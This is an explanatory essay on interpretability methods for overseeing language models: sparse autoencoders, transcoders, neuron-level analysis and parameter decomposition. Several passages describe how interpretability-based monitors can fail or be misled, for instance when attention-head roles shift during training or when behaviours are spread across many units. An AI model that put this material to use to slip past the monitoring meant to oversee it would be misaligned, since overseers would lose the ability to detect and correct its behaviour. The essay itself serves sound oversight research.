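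The structure of the data can give stronger guidance. Rosas worked out closed levels from symmetries before running the letter network, which had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in all eight orientations. Groupings derived from the symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings of the same size. The method worked, but the case was unusually favourable because the experimenter chose patterns with exact symmetries and the formula for the weights passed those symmetries on to the network. English text has no such obvious list of symmetries.

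A third reason for optimism is that separately trained networks often develop similar parts. One example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as induction heads formed. An overseer could reasonably look for induction heads in the next transformer before finding any other evidence of them.

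Rajpal and Goodman varied the fixed settings of their small network 100 ways and scored how independent the learned summary became of those settings, with 1 meaning that no trace of them was detectable. On the training data, the score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the rise coming within about eight passes through the data. But when they scrambled the order of the training targets, so that the network could not learn the task's temporal structure, the score still reached about 0.85. Some of the agreement between networks therefore came from training itself rather than from the task. An overseer who finds the same component in two models still has to check that it contributes to the behaviour at issue.

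### The case for treating the level as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice of explanatory object (a neuron, feature or circuit) is a hypothesis to test. They warn that researchers tend to start with a favourite object, get promising results and conclude that the behaviour is organised at that level. A method that looks for neurons will return some even if a larger group would explain more.

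Examples from neuroscience and machine learning count against any fixed rule for choosing a level of description. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still identify an animal's task from neural activity after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to that task. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Yet other researchers found single units in image networks that had recognisable meanings and changed the output when manipulated. Always favouring single neurons would fail in the first two cases, and always favouring large groups would miss the units in the third.

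*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) argues more broadly that mechanistic interpretability works at the wrong level because it uses low-level components as the variables of high-level explanations. This also prejudges the level of description, though only by ruling one out. Evidence from training partly supports the paper's claim.

Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In a model with 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that function just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance on the tasks held steady through these changes.

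The procedure also remained stable. In the name task, early heads detect the repeated name, a second group uses this information to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. For each step, Tigges and colleagues disabled the relevant heads, then measured the damage as a share of the damage from disabling everything that could have influenced the step. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final group. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Models of up to 2.8 billion parameters showed much the same pattern, though the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used.

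A monitor attached to head 6 of layer 4 would have stopped working a tenth of the way through training, while a description of the three steps would have remained correct. Turnover also occurred late in training, when the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" sometimes changed considerably. However, the test is somewhat biased towards finding a stable procedure, because the researchers worked out the procedure from the finished model and then looked for it only in versions that already contained all the relevant types of head. They could have missed a different procedure earlier in training. They also warn that harder tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that all their models come from one family.

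Sparse autoencoders show a similar contrast between small and large units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. The researchers counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run produced a feature pointing in nearly the same direction. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little damage to the model's predictions.

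Each of these unstable features arose by chance from the starting values, but together they occupied a subspace, a limited set of directions, that was much the same from run to run. Similarly, two surveyors could describe positions on one flat field using different pairs of axes, such as north and east or north-east and north-west, and still agree about the field. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although traces of the plane itself were recognisable across runs.

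This is good evidence that an unstable feature can belong to a stable larger unit, but it does not show that larger units are always better. More than half of the single features were already stable, and an overseer who needs a stable feature gains little from the subspace around it. The shared subspace is also broad, with an effective size of roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so it gives far less information about a particular prompt than a single feature would. The researchers do not claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature in real models.

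### Testing the neighbouring levels

An overseer can use prior knowledge to choose a starting level, then revise it if experimental results contradict it. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the behaviour precisely, testing the proposed object against adjacent levels, and revisiting the choice when the evidence comes in. They do not require searching every possible level.

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its assistant is about to copy a customer's name into a public message. Drawing on earlier work on names, the team first proposes monitoring one attention head and treating it as either active or inactive. Before running any tests, the team writes down what this description should predict and how large an error it can accept.

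The first test checks whether the alarm needs detail from one level down. The team collects runs in which the head is active and sorts them by a finer detail, such as which features are present in the head's input. If the assistant copies the name in 20% of runs of each kind, the alarm can ignore that detail. If the rates are 10% and 40%, the alarm has to treat the two kinds separately. The team should also create each condition by activation patching, because two internal states can look interchangeable in ordinary use but behave differently after an intervention, as in the shuffled chain.

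In the second test, one level up, the team disables the head and checks whether the assistant still copies names. If it does, other heads may be taking over, and the team should disable them along with the first. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Silencing only one side would not have shown that each half could restore the other. A comparable result in the assistant would make the group of heads the better unit for the alarm.

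The team then revises the proposal and tests the levels directly above and below it. It might keep two levels, using the group's role to define what the alarm should detect and the current list of heads to run it. It can stop when moving up or down a level no longer improves the predictions it needs by enough to justify the extra work. After further training, the team should check the list of heads first, since the heads are the parts most likely to have changed.

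## Choosing the smallest unit: neurons or learned features

Circuits and modules consist of smaller parts, so an overseer who wants to find one has to start from a list of them. For a transformer's MLP blocks, the main candidates are the transformer's own neurons and the features that a second network learns from the transformer's activations. After 2023, much of the field worked with learned features. In 2026, several groups argued for going back to neurons, and researchers still dispute their results.

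### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An alarm based on this neuron would not show a reviewer which kind of text had set it off.

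Early attempts to describe neurons in words also went badly. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, or overlapping features. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to record three features. It can represent them by three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

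feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two activations are the sum of the arrows for the features present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow, adds the two results and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for features 1, 2 and 3 |
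|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly. Two that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out, so the arrangement works well only if features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each appears independently in half of all inputs, about 57% do. Each neuron responds to more than one feature. The first rises for feature 1 and falls for the other two, while the second rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3.

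Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and the LessWrong forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. A model has a single on-off neuron, and its text contains four features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to train models whose neurons each respond to one feature,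 preferring to separate the features of ordinary models after training.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples in language models of both neurons with one meaning and neurons that represent several features in superposition. Nobody could predict which kind a given neuron would be.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the arrows when nobody knows them. It turns a vector of activations x into a list f of feature activations, usually much longer than x but mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x from that list:

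f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all four to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, while the sum penalises it for using many features or using them strongly. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging D. The analyst chooses the number of features, m, and the size of the penalty, λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations.

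Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with 512 neurons. They avoided more powerful methods partly because those might find features the model itself could not use. The training did not depend on how a feature affects the model's output, so they could use those effects as a separate check on what each feature meant. Readable features alone would be weak evidence, since interpretability methods can also produce them from untrained networks.

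A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP block and has to reproduce the block's output. Its training therefore reduces

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, while a transcoder replaces the calculation between two places. This replacement lets researchers draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influence which others on a given prompt. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) extends the method to attention, using separate transcoders to replace the parts of each attention block as well as the MLP.

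Neither tool reproduces the network exactly. Arora and colleagues point out that the leftover error has no interpretation, so a circuit that depends on the error contains a part that nobody can explain.

### How the length of the list changes the features

Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. This is called feature splitting, and it might be harmless if larger autoencoders only added detail to the features found by smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger autoencoders approach a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up only of features that do not break down further.

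In their stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature has supplied missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too much computing, so they used the angle between features as a guide. A feature usually helped if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

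By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger autoencoder had no counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger one's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed some information altogether, which is a more serious fault than describing it coarsely.

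Other features in the larger autoencoders each resembled several features in a smaller one. The training penalty on active features can explain this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. With six features, one for each colour and each shape, a blue square activates two. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. The larger set is sparser, but it has no separate features for blue and square.

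To see whether real features were compounds of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from a large one. It rebuilt each direction from an average of four entries in a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein was split into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen features, they gave a language model descriptions of the feature's entries and asked it to pick the matching feature from five. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

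This is good evidence that large autoencoders learn compound features, but not that the features are only compounds. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may include something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues studied just two language models and are unsure whether canonical features exist. They recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

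For an overseer, this adds to the difficulty Gerasimov and colleagues found when they changed only the random starting values. Even if training always gave the same result for a given size, two analysts could choose different sizes and report different features.

### The case for returning to neurons

Arora and colleagues argued in January 2026 that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons' own activations. Each output coordinate mixes all the neurons together, so, as with the residual stream, there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

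They compared the alternatives on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each part influenced the choice of verb. They kept the most influential parts, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates. With an older way of estimating influence, neurons did somewhat worse than autoencoder features. With a better method, neurons matched the features, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results.

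The experiment removed a main reason for assuming that features give smaller circuits, and additional tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. A better set of features might still do better than neurons, since agreement is a simple grammatical task and the autoencoders for Llama came from one published collection.

In an October essay, Cammarata disputed the original case for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after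 ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

A clean new network does not show what the old one was doing. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons, which seemed to expand into neighbouring concepts, a process the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well think its inputs were unrelated.

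Some evidence from InceptionV1 does not fit this account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. Cammarata's architectural explanation mainly concerns the late layers, so it does not explain this result.

Cammarata gives rough figures from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

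The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. On each run, the researchers kept the most strongly active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

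They then traced which parts of the network activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single or dominant mode. AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also responded to Utah.

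In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They could also use descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

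Most early descriptions of neurons stated what activates them. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron then contributes. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so very different inputs can lead to the same contribution. The "John" neuron responds to inputs that seem unrelated, a password cracker and a Gospel, but its effect seems simple. A positive activation adds the vector and a negative one subtracts it, so an analyst who pools them may mistake two clear roles for one muddled role.

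The fixed vector could still combine unrelated concepts. To check, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to put vectors into words. The lens is based on how small changes in a layer's activations affect later calculations, averaged over many positions in text. They used it to get their figure of about 1% or less for cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.

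The 1% figure is only as reliable as the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved lens largely discards these positions and better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If the older lens overlooked a neuron's second concept, Shone and Dunlap would have counted that neuron as clean.

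Whether the John neuron is a good unit also depends on the overseer's job. It helps explain why the model answered "John". But an alarm for password cracking that relied on it would go off during questions about the Bible, however simple the neuron's output is. Monitoring requires knowing what activates a component, and investigating or editing also requires knowing what the component changes.

Learned features need the same scrutiny. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread observes that two features can both be active on a prompt but connect to different later features, so that only one of them affects the answer. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt optimised the vector to do this, so ordinary features and neurons may rarely behave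 this way. Still, neurons and features activate at varying strengths, and an analyst cannot assume that a direction means the same thing at every strength.

### Objections to the neuron results

The figures describe neurons on the texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a network should predict its behaviour in new situations. It suggests testing theories on harder material, including patterns the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). These inputs also matter most in an audit.

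A model's weights fix each neuron's output vector, although researchers rely on text to interpret it. Learned features depend more on the dataset, because the autoencoder learns even their directions from it. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 autoencoders on 300 million tokens of web text. If that text lacked a kind of input, the autoencoders had little chance to learn a feature for it.

The objection about rare modes is harder to answer. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would pass nearly any test on ordinary text. The pruning result is an average, so it could also hide rare failures. If a model's loss is 2 per token, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. The rise could be 0.058 on every token, or 5.8 on one token in a hundred and nothing on the others. An increase of 5.8 makes the correct token about 330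 times less likely.

Cammarata replies that a neuron's minor uses are usually related to its main one, as when a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of that neuron's other uses seemed unrelated, but often it was predicting that the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it analysed only earlier text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but say that even these have few modes and that their methods can identify them. This is reassuring about typical neurons, but an auditor searching for one hidden behaviour cannot assume that the neurons involved are typical.

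inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models. It set the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion while having more active parts to explain.

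These counts are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons, because preserving everything a model predicts takes far more neurons than preserving its choice between "does" and "do". The larger number is the relevant one for certifying a whole model.

The 7.8% figure excludes one expert, which handles every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai, in the same study, counted that expert and ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and notes that that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

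Another difficulty is that a model often spreads one fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They argue that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so an analyst can still read how the model recalls the fact. This helps explain the model's answer, but it doesn't solve the problem for someone trying to delete the fact.

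It is also unclear how far the results extend to the laboratories' own models. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. testingthewaters points out that outsiders cannot check models with unpublished architectures, though it seems reasonable to expect at least some of the results to carry over.

### What speaks for each unit

Neurons are already part of the network, so two analysts who list them get the same list, and neither has to train a second network or account for its errors. Following neurons through training also takes less work, because an overseer does not have to fit a new autoencoder to each version of the model. Shone and Dunlap report in their second part that neurons can help an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning has hidden.

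Learned features can describe parts of a network that have no neurons, most importantly the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that superposition occurs in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. The argument is mostly theoretical, but it has some support from a method for dividing a network's weights, which found fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the argument is correct, features suit the stream and neurons suit the MLP blocks, so evidence for features in the stream does not count against neurons in the MLP blocks, or vice versa.

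A feature can also combine many neurons into one unit, which is useful when a single concept or fact is spread across them. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva build features from groups of neurons, partly because autoencoder features often perform poorly when researchers test their causal effects.

An overseer examining an MLP block could reasonably start with its neurons, and train a transcoder only if the neurons leave too many parts to explain. The transcoder should then explain the same behaviour with fewer parts, on the prompts that matter to the overseer and with its error counted. Arora and colleagues want researchers to compare any new method for learning features with neurons, which recent work on circuits had not done.

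## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Neurons and learned features both describe a network's activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading activations does not explain the computations that produced them. A transcoder imitates a computation, but it uses its own weights. An overseer who finds a dangerous step in a transcoder still has to identify which of the model's weights perform it. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the model's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights.

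Any set of weights can be split in endlessly many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a network does not need all its mechanisms for every input. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons in several layers, but they expect a single vector of weights to implement it. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact. They therefore look for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

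### From gradients to adversarial removal

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from January 2025, estimates how much each component matters for an input by using gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the weights change. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest. It also penalizes components that spread over many layers or directions. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error.

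It was impractical for anything larger, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each component was as big as the whole network, so a thousand components took up a thousand times the network's memory. The analyst also had to choose k in advance, and only a narrow range of settings gave the right answer. Finally, gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

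The stochastic method, published that June, fixed these problems. It splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, learns to predict which pieces the network needs for each input, and checks the predictions by scaling down the other pieces by random amounts. It succeeded on the same toy networks and on two harder ones where the earlier method had failed.

Random checks proved too lenient for language models. A deliberate search could still make the predictions worse than random guessing by removing only pieces marked as unnecessary. Some pieces also did two unrelated jobs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversarial search for the most damaging removals, and a penalty that encourages the splitting of pieces with several jobs during training.

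### The adversarial method step by step

The method first writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input points along one direction, V, and adds that multiple of another direction, U, to the output. The sum and difference components of the bank's loan layer are both rank-one. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. A remainder, Δ, makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original matrix.

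Next, a second transformer takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance, g, at every token position. A subcomponent with g = 1 must stay intact, while one with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. The remainder always has g = 0.

The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0.4, the mask lies between 0.4 and 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The model runs again with these masked weights.

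Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance values together to reduce a weighted sum of five terms. In the formulas below, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's. S_c is the sum of g^p for subcomponent c over the n token positions in a batch of text, and N is the number of weights.

| Loss term | Formula | Purpose |
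|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | D for randomly drawn r | Makes typical removals harmless |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Largest D that a search over r can find | Makes the worst removals harmless |
| Importance | (S₁ + S₂ + …)/n | Marks few subcomponents as needed at each position |
| Frequency | (S₁ log₂(1 + S₁) + S₂ log₂(1 + S₂) + …)/n | Splits subcomponents that do several jobs |
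| Remainder | Sum of the squared entries of Δ, divided by N | Leaves little for the remainder to do |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance term closer to a plain count of the subcomponents in use. A plain count doesn't favor splitting a subcomponent that does two jobs. The count is 100 (before dividing by n) for one subcomponent needed at 100 positions, and also for two needed at 50 positions each. The frequency term is about 666 for the single subcomponent and 567 for the pair, so splitting it lowers the penalty.

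For the adversarial term, an optimiser adjusts r in whatever direction makes the predictions worse. It takes three steps per batch and carries the result over to the next batch, because a fresh search each time would take too much compute.

### Why every combination of removals counts

Suppose a network's output is 5, and that on this input component A adds 3 while component B subtracts 3.

| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Output |
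|---|---|---|
| All | All | 5 |
| None | None | 5 |
| All | None | 8 |
| None | All | 2 |
| Half | All | 3.5 |

Someone who removed A and B together would conclude that neither is necessary. But later deleting A alone, perhaps because it contributes to something dangerous on other inputs, would change this output from 5 to 2. Bushnaq and colleagues require every subset of components that includes the important ones to give the right output, so A and B both count as important here.

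Random masks would catch this pair fairly easily, since they change the output by 1 on average and the worst mask changes it by 3. They work much less well when the damage is spread across many pairs. With 100 cancelling pairs of size 0.1, random masks typically shift the output by about 0.4, while the worst mask, which only a deliberate search is likely to find, shifts it by 10.

A decomposition that explains nothing could also pass a test that only removes all the unneeded components at once. An analyst could make a separate component for each training text that gives the right output on that text, and mark it as important only there. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network's internals. It would fail the stricter rule, because putting back the components for other texts would ruin the output.

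The rule also lets an overseer combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one prompt and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, an overseer could collect many correct case studies that do not combine into an explanation of the whole model.

Bushnaq and colleagues show that a weaker test, which keeps only the chosen subcomponents and removes the rest, can be very misleading. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Keeping only six subcomponents raises this to 0.895, and the six suggest a simple explanation involving a female noun and a verb. But an adversarial choice of masks for the other subcomponents reduces the probability to less than 0.0005, because the six can produce the answer but do not suppress other pathways that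 favour different words. When the researchers used an adversarial search to choose the subcomponents, they needed 150, and the probability under adversarial masking was 0.443.

### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, about 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token position. For comparison, the MLP blocks alone contain 12,288 neurons.

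The table shows how well the model predicts new text when it runs on the subcomponents without the remainder. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the others scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
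| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 returns the model to its performance about an eighth of the way through training. An account based only on the needed subcomponents therefore misses much of what the model learned later. Other methods have a similar problem. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features reduced the model's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training, though the two figures are comparable only if both models used their training with similar efficiency.

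The decomposition also fails under a long adversarial search for damaging ways to remove supposedly unnecessary subcomponents. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, by which point the removals have destroyed the model's predictions.

Some of this failure may be harmless. Suppose 100 idle circuits each add noise of 0.1 or −0.1 to an output. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 1. A search that removes only the negative contributions leaves about 5, although the network wasn't using any of these circuits. To make such selective removal harder, the evaluation applies one choice of r to a whole batch of texts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking for robustness to the removals that people would realistically make. That may be enough for somebody editing a model, but a regulator would want to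 know who decides which removals are realistic. The researchers think much greater robustness is achievable.

### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, their method damaged predictions less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. The comparison was uneven because their method trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually learn to copy each block's output. When both had the same training goal, the advantage disappeared, and the loss rose by about 0.23 with one set of transcoders and 0.42 with their method's subcomponents.

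However, those transcoders had learned to work with clean inputs from the original model. They raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one instead received the errors of those before it. Transcoders trained to expect errors did badly on clean inputs. The subcomponents raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. This is good evidence that the transcoders trained to expect errors had partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which matters to an overseer who wants to study one block at a time.

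The subcomponents also showed little feature splitting. When the number available varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 by this experiment's count, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. However, individual subcomponents matched only weakly between runs with different random starting values, so the stable count does not mean that training finds the same subcomponents each time.

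### Computations spread over several heads

An attention head sets how much it attends to an earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. A subcomponent of the query or key matrix can span all the heads in a layer, so the method can find attention behaviours that do not belong to any single head.

In one layer, a single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent direct attention to recent tokens. Both have substantial weight in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference.

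The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make most of the heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Dividing the model by head would therefore spread each of these behaviours over several heads and put parts of both in the same head. A monitor on one head could miss much of the behaviour it was meant to detect.

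The method separates mechanisms partly by when the network uses them, which limits its ability to separate mechanisms that, like the recent-token pair, are important at nearly every position. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reply concedes that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token.

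### Editing the model by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. When they replaced the output direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction for the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

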